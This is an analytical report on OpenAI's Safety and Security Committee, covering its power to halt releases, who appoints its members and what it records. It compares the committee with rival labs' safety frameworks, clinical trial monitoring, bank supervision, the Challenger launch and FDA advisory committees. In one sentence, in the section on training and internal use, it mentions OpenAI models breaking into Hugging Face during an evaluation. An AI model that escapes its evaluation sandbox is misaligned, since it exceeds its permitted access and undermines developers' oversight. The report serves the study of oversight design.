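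A stronger design would let committee members talk to testers without a manager in the room, or send members outside evaluators' reports directly. Either would be a small burden compared with a launch delay. The main objection is that raw evidence can overwhelm people who have other jobs, so direct access helps only a committee with the time and expertise to use it.

Kolter's right to sit in on the company's meetings lets him learn about a planned product months ahead, which is valuable. The drawback is that he also hears about revenue targets and a rival's launch date, which he is supposed to ignore.

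### Which interests members may weigh

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must normally balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of other people affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Under Paragraph 8, however, OpenAI Group PBC's certificate of incorporation must require its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The rule expressly covers the SSC's actions and decisions.

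This rule should make it easier for directors to vote for an expensive halt. A shareholder who sued over the lost revenue would have trouble arguing that directors should have considered it, because the certificate barred them from doing so. A director would also break the rule by approving a doubtful model because the company was about to raise money, though this could be hard to prove.

The mission is so broad, however, that a motivated person can describe nearly any business reason as serving it. The rule therefore limits the motives for a decision more than the decision itself.

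The rule also applies only once someone recognises that a decision concerns safety. If managers present a launch date as purely commercial, the company's board can balance interests as usual until someone objects to that description.

A certificate of incorporation is a better place for such a rule than a company policy, because changing a certificate takes a formal amendment. Paragraph 7 lists amendments that need the nonprofit's written approval, including any change to the article that states the mission. The mission-only rule isn't on that list. If the rule is in another article, the nonprofit would have to rely mainly on its power to replace the company's directors, or argue that a change to it disproportionately harmed the nonprofit's special class of shares.

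A developer could instead target members' incentives by forbidding them to own shares, while leaving them free to consider anything. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a member owns stock.

### Who sits on the committee, and who chose them

Besides Kolter and Nakasone, the independent committee of September 2024 included Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. According to Inside Philanthropy, D'Angelo is the only remaining director from the board that briefly removed Altman as chief executive in 2023, so the committee includes someone who has been through a serious fight with Altman.

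Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, bringing it to five members if none of the original four has left. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but the OpenAI Foundation, which appointed him, says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. The Foundation's announcement says that, as a government adviser, he will recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His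 appointment gives OpenAI's committee an expert evaluator but reduces the help he can give the government with evaluations.

Until a second AI researcher joined, Kolter was the only one on the committee, and the other members came from business, the military and law. A lone expert has to convince colleagues who can't easily check his reasoning, and they may reasonably hesitate to stop a flagship product on one person's word. Two experts can test each other's concerns first, but if they disagree, the other three members have to decide which of them to believe.

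The Foundation's board, which OpenAI says includes Altman, decides who serves on the committee. The memorandum gives members little protection. It bars the chair from the company's board and names Kolter as chair when the restructuring took effect, but it sets no terms of office or grounds for removal. California must receive notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but replacing a member arguably doesn't change that authority. If the Foundation's board resented a halt, it could probably appoint more agreeable members without notifying anyone first.

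Fixed terms, with removal only for misconduct, would make this harder, but they would also protect a member who proved careless or incompetent. A developer could let outsiders appoint some members if it trusted them not to choose people for political reasons. On a committee this small, one bad appointment could do a lot of damage by making decisions too strict or too lenient.

### Who can overrule a halt, and what ends it

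If the contract gives the SSC a true right of approval, the company's board can't overrule the committee without breaching the contract. The Foundation's own board may be able to overrule it, because that board created the committee's authority by resolution, and a board can normally take back what it has delegated. The memorandum should prevent the Foundation's board from abolishing the power, but it is less clear whether the board could reverse one particular halt while leaving the power in place.

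An override may be reasonable, because five people can make a mistake and a committee that knows nobody can correct it may hesitate to act. But overriding the committee shouldn't be easy. A developer could require a two-thirds vote of the parent's board, with written reasons and a copy to the attorney general. This would let the board correct a foolish halt while making it embarrassing to cancel a sensible one.

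OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* confirmed in February 2025 that a delay lasts until the safety concerns are resolved. Whoever decides that the concerns are resolved holds most of the power. If managers decide, the committee can make them respond to its concerns but can't require the response to be good. The natural reading is that the committee decides, since the concerns are its own.

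A halt could also expire automatically, say after 30 days, unless the committee renewed it. This would keep a launch from being delayed just because members were busy, but it would also let managers wait out a divided committee. The difference between approval and objection matters again here, because once the halt expires, the developer can release the model if the committee has done nothing.

### What leaves a record

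Under paragraph 17 of the memorandum, OpenAI must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Under paragraph 18, senior company staff must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. SSC members, who would know most about halts, don't have to attend, though the office can still ask about halts because OpenAI must work with it on the agenda.

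No paragraph requires OpenAI to record or publish a halt. The effect was visible in September 2026, when OpenAI published a post explaining at some length why it had delayed its Astra model and why it now considered the model safe to release. The post refers to the Preparedness Framework several times but never mentions the SSC, so readers can't tell whether the committee voted, added conditions or only received a briefing.

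A safety committee has decent reasons not to publish everything. A detailed account of why a model is dangerous could help attackers, and members may speak less freely if they expect their remarks to become public. These reasons justify delaying or summarizing what is published, but they don't justify keeping no record. OpenAI could publish a yearly count of launches reviewed, conditions imposed and releases halted, and give the attorney general a confidential log with the reasons.

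If the log also noted what further testing found, somebody could start to estimate how well the committee tells dangerous models from safe ones.

### Training and internal use

Paragraph 11, the halting clause, doesn't mention training or internal use, but on paper the approval right in paragraph 9 may cover them. Paragraph 9 quotes the 2024 consent on OpenAI's safety processes "with respect to model development and deployment", and the approval right applies to the company's actions on safety and security "as described above".

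The committee may well oversee OpenAI's processes without approving each use of them. For example, it might approve the policy on sandboxes but have no say over what runs in a sandbox on a given day. But after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, it is hard to argue that a safety committee should concern itself only with launches.

Committee votes don't suit training very well. Staff constantly start, adjust and restart runs, often at short notice, and directors who tried to approve each one would soon be approving them without reading the details. It would make more sense for the committee to set conditions and require staff to stop when they can't meet them. OpenAI already has roughly this kind of rule, as it now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. If the committee had to approve any exception, it would have some control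 over training without having to supervise it.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's competitors have similar policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists capability thresholds among the common elements. Management at any of these companies can decide not to release a model that its policy would allow. OpenAI is unusual because a body separate from management can also block such a release.

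Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, left the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff did a full capability assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one they had assessed. Before deploying a model they judged to be safely below the next threshold, the two executives had to send their decision, the capability report and any feedback to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

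Anthropic's Trust has only indirect power over a launch. Its trustees own no Anthropic shares, choose their own successors, and can elect a majority of the company's directors. Trustees who learned of a dangerous launch could complain, and they could eventually elect directors willing to replace the chief executive, but this would take far longer than the launch. They are probably more independent than the members of OpenAI's committee, but they have no comparable power to stop a single release. A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

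Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a model that had reached a critical capability level could go into general release only after an internal governance body had approved its safety case as adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The framework also extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, so it explicitly covered some risks that arise before release.

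Google DeepMind's process has two weaknesses. Its safety councils consist of insiders, and one of the company's co-founders leads the council for the most advanced systems. These insiders understand the models very well, but they work for the company that wants to launch them. The second weakness is that a model needs a safety case only if it reaches a critical capability level, so a model that the tests wrongly place below that level doesn't need one.

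Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 left release decisions to senior leaders. After a risk assessment, they could ask for more testing, require further safeguards or approve the model. Meta promised not to release a model it rated high-risk until safeguards had brought the risk down to moderate, and to stop developing one it rated critical. The framework gave no body outside management a veto over a model that met these conditions.

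### The committee promised in the White House Accord

All four companies have since promised some board oversight. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times) lists the accord's four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

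According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the committee oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and must make sure the company fixes the problems they find. This is mainly a duty to check that the company's safeguards work. Neither outlet reports an express power to halt a release or to demand more than the company's own standards require, though a committee could argue that it can't ensure a problem is fixed unless it can hold the launch in the meantime.

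The Accord goes further than OpenAI's memorandum in one respect, because its committee hears from the outside auditor as well as from staff. Paragraph 10 of the memorandum ties the information Kolter receives to what the company tells its directors. If OpenAI designated the SSC as its committee under the Accord, the SSC would have both the power to halt releases and a source of information that managers don't write. However, the Accord calls for a committee of the company's own board, and the SSC is a committee of the parent's board, so OpenAI might have to interpret that wording loosely or set up a second committee.

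The promise may matter most at Google and Meta, whose 2025 frameworks relied on insiders. Its effect depends on who picks the committee's members. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so he could replace the directors on any committee that defied him. The Accord does not set up a common auditor or testing method, and nobody can enforce it in court. However, the signatories agreed to meet regularly on standards and accepted that its measures might later become law.

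The table compares the five arrangements. For Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, it describes their 2025 policies, parts of which may since have changed.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can stop a launch that meets the thresholds** | Management or the SSC | Management | Management | Management | No express power for the committee |
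| **Approval or objection** | "Effective approval right"; contract unpublished | Two executives approve; board and Trust informed first | Internal body approves the safety case | Senior leaders approve | Oversight only |
| **What triggers review** | A "major" release | A notably more capable model | Reaching a critical capability level | A risk assessment of a frontier model | Reports from staff and auditor |
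| **Main information** | What the company's directors receive, plus what the SSC demands | Capability report and feedback | Safety case | Risk assessment | Internal and outside reports |
| **Interests on safety questions** | Mission only | Profit, people affected and public benefit | Those of an ordinary company | Those of an ordinary company | No special rule reported |
| **Who chooses the members** | The Foundation's board | The company chooses the executives; the Trust can elect most directors | The company | The company | Each company |
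| **Who can overrule a decision** | Possibly the Foundation's board | The board of directors | Senior Google management, presumably | The chief executive, presumably | No rule reported |
| **What ends a halt** | Resolving the safety concerns | Meeting the required safeguards | An adequate safety case | Reducing the risk to moderate | Fixing the problem |
| **Training and internal use** | Perhaps, through the approval right | The officer approves relevant training decisions | Some large-scale internal use | Development stops at critical risk | Controls apply during training |

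## What do other fields show about bodies that may be stricter than the written limit?

OpenAI's committee has had its power for about two years, and none of OpenAI's main competitors gives a body outside management the same power, so there are few AI cases to learn from. Clinical trials, banking, spaceflight and drug regulation have decades of experience with people who want to be stricter than a written limit. In clinical trials and banking, allowing a body to be stricter works fairly well. In spaceflight, engineers with a good objection failed to stop a launch in 1986, partly because no written limit supported them. American drug regulation shows how much a committee achieves when its advice isn't binding.

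### Clinical trials

A large clinical trial usually has a data monitoring committee of a few independent doctors and statisticians, who look at the results while the trial is running. They can compare deaths and side effects between the groups, which the investigators normally can't do until the end. The committee can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is hurting people, or if it is working so well that it would be wrong to keep giving other patients a placebo.

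The written limit is a stopping boundary, which specifies how big the difference between the groups must be before the committee considers stopping the trial early. Statisticians express the difference in standard errors, which measure how much it would vary by chance. The conventional threshold at the end of a trial is 1.96 standard errors, because a useless drug would produce a difference at least that large only 5% of the time. But a committee that checks the results five times during the trial, and stops whenever the difference exceeds 1.96, would stop about 14% of trials of useless drugs.

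The boundary therefore has to be stricter early on. In one common design, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, the limit at look $k$ out of $K$ is

$$z_k = c\sqrt{K/k}.$$

With five looks, $c$ is about 2.04. The difference must exceed 4.56 standard errors at the first look, 2.63 at the third and 2.04 at the last. These thresholds keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

Committees mostly treat these numbers as guidance, because a boundary usually covers only one or two outcomes in one trial. *Multi-centre, randomised, open-label, blinded endpoint assessed, trial of corticosteroids plus intravenous immunoglobulin* describes a trial of steroids for children with Kawasaki disease. Its strict guideline is to stop for benefit only if chance alone would produce such a result less than one time in a thousand. The committee also considers side effects, other outcomes and findings from other studies,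 and it records its reasons if it disregards the guideline. *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke* sets out the plan for a trial of blood-thinning drugs after a brain haemorrhage. The investigators wanted "proof beyond reasonable doubt" before stopping but thought it impossible to define this precisely, so they adopted a working principle that a difference of at least three standard errors may be needed.

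A trial's committee has more freedom when the issue is harm. In *Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment*, a British trial of drugs to prevent blood clots after vein treatment, the committee can decide to stop the trial if it thinks an excess of events is causing avoidable harm. It doesn't need a statistical criterion, but a steering committee must endorse the decision.

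Some of this asymmetry has a mathematical reason. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide for people who write trial protocols, gives an example in which the trial may continue even after the drug has crossed the boundary for success. Continuing doesn't raise the risk of approving a useless drug, but declaring success before the boundary would. The trial's committee can therefore ask for more evidence of benefit than the boundary requires but can't safely accept less, which is close to the SSC's one-way discretion.

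The Coronary Drug Project is the classic example of a committee that waited for more data. According to *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, the project enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack and divided them into six groups between 1966 and 1969. One group took clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol. At several early reviews, mortality was significantly lower in this group than on placebo at the conventional 5% level. The committee knew that repeated looks at several drugs would produce some such differences by chance, so it let the trial continue. The advantage then disappeared. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* gives the final five-year mortality as 20.0% on clofibrate and 20.9% on placebo, a difference of about 0.6 standard errors given the size of the groups.

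The same project also stopped a treatment before the evidence of harm had reached the conventional limit of 1.96 standard errors. By 1971, 14.8% of the men taking dextrothyroxine, a form of thyroid hormone, had died, compared with 12.5% on placebo. The difference was roughly 1.8 standard errors, and a proper boundary for an interim analysis would have been even higher than 1.96. The evidence of harm was suggestive at best, but there was no sign of a benefit that would justify exposing more men to the risk.

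Trial designers may also leave stopping decisions to discretion because they haven't thought about the question. Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016), in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial*, complained that trial protocols often leave stopping guidelines vague or omit them. A trial of a drug to reduce bleeding in bladder cancer surgery, *Tranexamic Acid versus Placebo to Prevent Blood Transfusion during Radical Cystectomy*, has no early stopping rules and leaves the decision to its safety board. The board's three experts may well decide sensibly, but nobody can compare their decision with a standard they accepted beforehand.

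The SSC resembles a monitoring committee in that a few part-time experts see confidential results and can act before the results reach a numerical threshold. The biggest difference is that the Coronary Drug Project had a placebo group and hundreds of deaths to compare, while the SSC has no comparison group and, if the tests have worked as intended, reviews models before they have hurt anybody. The two decisions above also went in opposite directions, and the project's committee could distinguish clofibrate from dextrothyroxine partly because it had months of comparable figures on both.

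A monitoring committee usually has less formal power than the SSC, since it only makes recommendations, but ignoring it can be harder. In *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, a trial for people with colorectal cancer, the steering committee makes the final decision. It must send the monitoring committee's advice to an ethics committee and report any part it doesn't follow. Telling the attorney general whenever somebody overrules the SSC would work similarly.

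Stopping a trial by mistake is also harder to correct than halting a release by mistake. If investigators stop a trial early because a drug seems to work, many placebo patients will start taking it, and the comparison between the two groups is permanently lost. A developer that halts a release can reverse the decision the following week. Weak evidence can therefore justify a temporary halt to an AI model's release more easily than it can justify stopping a trial for benefit.

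### Bank supervisors who add to the minimum

Every year, bank supervisors require banks to hold more capital than the written minimum. Capital is shareholders' money and retained profits, which absorb losses before depositors lose anything. Pillar 1 of the international Basel rules sets the common minimum. A bank's best-quality capital, called CET1, must be at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and other assets, with riskier ones counting for more.

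Under Pillar 2, the supervisor studies each bank and can require more capital for risks that the common formula misses or underestimates. For example, a bank might lend too much to one industry or have managers who don't know what their traders are doing. By law, the supervisor can use Pillar 2 only to raise a bank's requirement, so it can't let a well-run bank go below 4.5%.

The European Central Bank (ECB) reviewed 108 banks in 2026, according to newmoney's *ΕΚΤ*. Libnanews' *Banks* (2026) reported that the average binding add-on for 2027 is 1.2% of risk-weighted assets in common equity tier 1 (CET1) capital, up from 1.1%, though rounding could account for part of the rise. At that average, a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €1.2 billion of capital. The ECB also recommends a further, non-binding 1.1%. Becker (2026) reported in *EZB* that the average total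 is 11.3%, including the add-on, the recommendation, the minimum and various buffers.

The average doesn't show the ECB's more targeted decisions. Becker also reported that the ECB set binding leverage requirements for 14 banks, to stop them from borrowing too much relative to their capital. It ordered 78 banks to fix weaknesses, about a quarter of which were in internal governance. In the previous round, the ECB (2025) gave six banks an add-on, averaging 0.16 percentage points, for lending to heavily indebted companies. Add-ons this small let the supervisor act on a modest concern without demanding too much.

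Before the ECB finalizes an add-on, it sends the bank a draft decision and must let it comment. The bank can then ask the ECB's Administrative Board of Review for an opinion, normally within a month, or sue in the EU's General Court within two months. The board's opinion doesn't bind the ECB, and neither step automatically suspends the requirement.

Banks sometimes win when they challenge a supervisor's decision in court. In 2020 the General Court annulled parts of ECB decisions that had made several French banks deduct certain payment commitments from their capital. The court accepted that the ECB could impose such a measure case by case, but found that it hadn't examined each bank's situation closely enough to do so.

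How many bank failures Pillar 2 has prevented is hard to tell, because supervisors set the largest add-ons for the banks they worry about most. Most banks also hold far more capital than they must. The ECB (2025) put the average CET1 ratio at 16.1% in the second quarter of 2025, nearly five percentage points above the average requirement and recommendation for the following year. The add-on therefore reduces the spare capital a typical bank could pay out to shareholders but doesn't force the bank to raise money.

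The most useful idea for AI here is a graded response, which paragraph 11 already allows. The SSC could impose conditions when it is slightly worried and order a full halt only when it has serious doubts. The ECB's revised method for banks, first used in 2026, also tries to avoid double-counting risks that the basic rules already cover. An AI committee could likewise ask for extra safeguards only against dangers that the thresholds don't cover.

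Unlike the SSC, bank supervisors have long records of loan defaults and can compare a hundred similar institutions every year. They can also correct a mistake at the next review, after a year in which the bank held somewhat too much or too little capital. If the SSC wrongly allows a release, people may have misused the model or copied its abilities before anyone reconsiders the decision.

Supervisors also have legal powers to enforce their decisions. If a bank ignores the ECB, the ECB can fine it and ultimately withdraw its licence. The SSC would have to rely on its contract with the company, on the nonprofit's right to replace the company's directors, or on an attorney general willing to go to court. But a bank can challenge its add-on in court, while an OpenAI product team that thinks a halt is unreasonable has no published route of appeal.

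### The night before Challenger

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's two solid rocket boosters, tried to stop the launch of Challenger planned for the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments to keep hot gas from escaping. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), and the engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber and make it seal too slowly. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) later reconstructed the events of that evening from testimony.

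The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), in January 1985, and that flight had the worst leak of soot past the first seal. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, therefore recommended in a teleconference that NASA not launch until the O-rings reached 53°F.

NASA had a written list of conditions for a launch, called launch commit criteria, but none covered the temperature of the joints. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing ones. He thought a 53°F limit might keep the shuttle from flying until April. George Hardy, another NASA official, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

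The engineers' evidence had weaknesses. Soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and when somebody asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, said later that he could see why NASA questioned the 53°F figure, but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature the motor had officially qualified for. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was still 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because such a large mass of propellant would barely cool even after hours in extreme cold.

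Thiokol could still have prevented the launch by sticking to its recommendation. Its managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, and Boisjoly recalled no engineer speaking in favour of it. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers agreed to recommend launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

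Lund's explanation for changing his mind is probably the most important part of the testimony for anyone designing a safety committee. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready. That evening, he said, he and his colleagues ended up trying to prove that the booster would fail, and they couldn't. The evidence was as ambiguous after the break as before it, but the ambiguity was now treated as a reason to launch. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer".

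The missing criterion affected what people reported as well as what they decided. Mulloy didn't tell Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about the argument, because no criterion had been violated and he considered the matter resolved at his level. On launch morning, an ice inspection team measured about 8°F on the lower part of the right-hand booster. The team didn't report this, because there was no criterion for surface temperature.

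NASA had restricted flights because of the O-rings since July 1985, after an earlier seal had eroded. But Mulloy, who could impose and waive this restriction, had waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the most senior official in the launch decision, knew about the restriction or the waivers. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that NASA would not have launched if it had known about the 53°F recommendation. This is easy to say afterwards, but it suggests that the launch went ahead because the objection didn't reach the person who had the power to stop it.

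### NASA's technical authority

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven in February 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a vigorous safety organisation after the lessons of Challenger but did not find one, according to chapter 7 of its report. The board's *CAIB recommendations* (2003) called for an independent engineering authority responsible for technical requirements and every waiver of them. Board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Warwick, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

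Under the board's more detailed list, which Spaceflight Now published, the authority alone would grant waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently check launch readiness. NASA headquarters would fund it directly. The power over anomalies matters because, before Challenger, the booster project hadn't classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so Aldrich's office didn't get the reports that would have tracked the problem from one flight to the next.

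NASA placed its Independent Technical Authority in the chief engineer's office, outside the shuttle programme's chain of command. SpaceRef reported that a task group reviewing NASA's changes considered the board's intent satisfied. In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned part of the foam insulation on its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and overruled them, and Discovery flew safely. The two officials had accepted his decision, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle.

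One safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin was right, since Challenger's O-rings had also survived many flights. But the 2006 process was clearly better than the one before the Challenger launch. The objection reached the person in charge with the objectors' names on it, and he took responsibility for going ahead. Under the reading of paragraph 11 that most favours the SSC, OpenAI's chief executive couldn't overrule the committee the way Griffin overruled the objectors.

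Spaceflight is the closest of these fields to AI releases in several ways. Launches are few, conditions differ each time, and the people who want to launch have a schedule to keep. NASA also had no outside regulator that could refuse a shuttle launch. OpenAI's staff could easily repeat the ice team's mistake by telling the SSC only about results that the Preparedness Framework requires, which would leave the committee with little basis for going beyond it. The chair could reduce this risk by asking the testers, before each release, what worried them that no threshold covers.

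The committee could also avoid Lund's trap by deciding beforehand who has to prove what. When there is doubt, the release is delayed if management must show that the model is safe enough, but goes ahead if the committee must show that it is dangerous. Paragraph 11 doesn't specify who has the burden of proof.

The Challenger launch decision also differs from a decision to release an AI model. Thiokol's engineers could examine hardware from earlier flights and had a fairly good idea how the joint might fail, while people who worry about a new AI model often have neither. Nobody could call Challenger back after ignition, but a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although this doesn't undo harm already done. It can't recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) it has published. The SSC's members are also less dependent than Thiokol's managers,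 whose company could hardly afford to lose NASA as a customer.

### What a non-binding vote achieves

In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it safe and effective. For difficult cases, the FDA can ask an advisory committee of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and usually vote. The committee may want more evidence for a drug than the FDA's staff do. But the FDA makes the final decision after considering the committee's advice, as GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) explains.

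The FDA usually does what its advisory committees recommend. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, looked at 409 meetings between 2010 and 2021. The FDA acted in line with the committee's vote in 262 of the 298 cases (88%) where the researchers could compare the vote with the outcome. For new drugs, the results depended on how long after the vote they checked the outcome.

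| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA agreed one year later | FDA agreed by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| **In favour of approval** | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| **Against approval** | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

A year after the vote, the FDA had followed negative votes about as often as positive ones. By November 2022, it had approved a third of the drugs a committee had voted against. Those approvals came a median of 700 days after the vote, compared with 74 days after a positive vote. Companies may have produced better evidence in the meantime, so many of these approvals don't mean the FDA ignored its experts. But the FDA rarely asked the committee again, so the members who had objected usually had no chance to say whether the new evidence satisfied them.

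Much of the 88% agreement would also be expected by chance, because the committees supported most new drugs and the FDA eventually approved most of them. If the votes had been unrelated to the decisions, the two would still have agreed about 62% of the time. The actual rate is well above that, but Daval and colleagues point out that the experts may persuade the FDA, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may set up the meeting to favour the answer it wants.

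Earlier research found a somewhat different pattern. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) covered 2008 to 2015 and found that when the FDA and its committees disagreed, the FDA tended to be less willing to approve the product. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reported that the FDA was more restrictive after 23% of favourable votes and less restrictive in 19% of cases. The earlier study followed each drug for only a year, which probably explains much of the difference.

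Some approvals clearly went against the committee. The experts voted 8 to 5 to delay selinexor, a blood cancer drug, until a further trial had results, but the FDA approved it in July 2019 without waiting. In 2021, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after a nearly unanimous negative vote and faced heavy criticism. Because the votes were public, anyone could see that the FDA had overruled its experts.

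The FDA can avoid that embarrassment by not consulting a committee. RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval* reported that the share of new drugs it approved that had first gone to a committee fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reported that in 2025 the head of the FDA's drug centre, George Tidmarsh, wanted to stop holding votes on individual drugs, saying "I don't think they're needed". BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* counted seven meetings that year, compared with an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024. Meetings resumed in 2026 after a nine-month gap, but BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* described the return as limited.

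Tidmarsh's argument was reasonable, since preparing for a meeting takes a lot of work from both the company and the FDA. But a body that receives advice will always find that argument attractive, especially when it expects to dislike the answer.

The FDA's record suggests that if OpenAI's management could treat the SSC's decisions as advice, it would still follow them most of the time, and an objection would often delay a release rather than block it permanently. A 700-day wait is long for a drug, but it would exceed an AI model's useful life, so management might be more tempted than the FDA to overrule an objection quickly. Management could also keep a launch off the committee's agenda by deciding that the release isn't "major".

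Even this comparison may overstate the influence of advice. The FDA doesn't sell the drugs it judges, so it loses no revenue when it refuses one, but OpenAI's management loses revenue when a release is delayed. The FDA also has results from trials in patients, and it can later change a drug's label or seek its withdrawal. Its committees vote in public, whereas outsiders would probably never hear about it if OpenAI's management overruled a private recommendation from the SSC. The company would therefore face little of the criticism that the FDA faced over aducanumab.

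## What do known decisions to delay or withhold models show?

Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed, restricted or withheld several well-known models. No public source shows that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) was responsible for any of these decisions. Kolter has testified that the committee asked for two delays, but it isn't clear which models he meant. The record is therefore better evidence of how cautious managers and staff can be than of what the committee does.

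### The committee's own record

OpenAI seems to have publicly connected only one model with a committee review, o1, from September 2024. OpenAI announced that the committee had reviewed the criteria for judging whether o1 was fit for launch and the results of its safety tests. The full board also reviewed the safety assessment. OpenAI didn't report what either body concluded or whether either asked for changes.

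The same announcement made the committee independent, so the members who reviewed o1 may still have included Altman and several senior employees. OpenAI also promised the committee regular reports on later models, including after their release. The committee needs such reports to object to a launch, but receiving them doesn't mean it ever objected.

In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required safeguards for one, because its proceedings are confidential. His refusal is almost no evidence either way, since he has a good reason to decline every time he is asked. If a chair answered "never" for as long as that was true, his first refusal to answer would reveal that the committee had intervened.

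Kolter's testimony six months later about the two delays was more informative, but it is still unclear whether the models had met OpenAI's thresholds. If the committee only wanted staff to finish safeguards that the Preparedness Framework already required, it was enforcing the framework rather than going beyond it. Some critics still doubt that the committee has the power to stop releases. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain wrote that the committee "supposedly" has an effective approval right over the company's actions.

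### Delays and limits without a known committee decision

In 2025 OpenAI twice postponed an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download. The second delay came a week before the planned launch. According to Somatirtha, in *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model*, Altman announced on X that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and look more closely at high-risk areas, and that he didn't know how long this would take. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, that August.

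Extra testing makes particular sense for a model that the developer can't withdraw after release. But OpenAI wasn't overruling its thresholds, since the framework calls for tests before release and Altman said OpenAI hadn't finished testing. The delay falls within the period that Kolter's testimony covered, so it could be one of the two delays that the committee requested, but the dates are the only evidence of a connection.

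Anthropic has no body like the SSC, so its decisions show what managers do without one. In 2026 it gave only limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of its most cyber-capable model, and in June it released a safer version of Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, as saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the June release.

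Penn's remark sounds like a description of a choice rather than a requirement, since a company only following its policy would more likely have cited it. But she was talking about the June release, so we can't tell from her remark whether Anthropic's policy required the earlier limits on the preview. If it didn't, Anthropic's managers went beyond their written rules without a committee making them do so.

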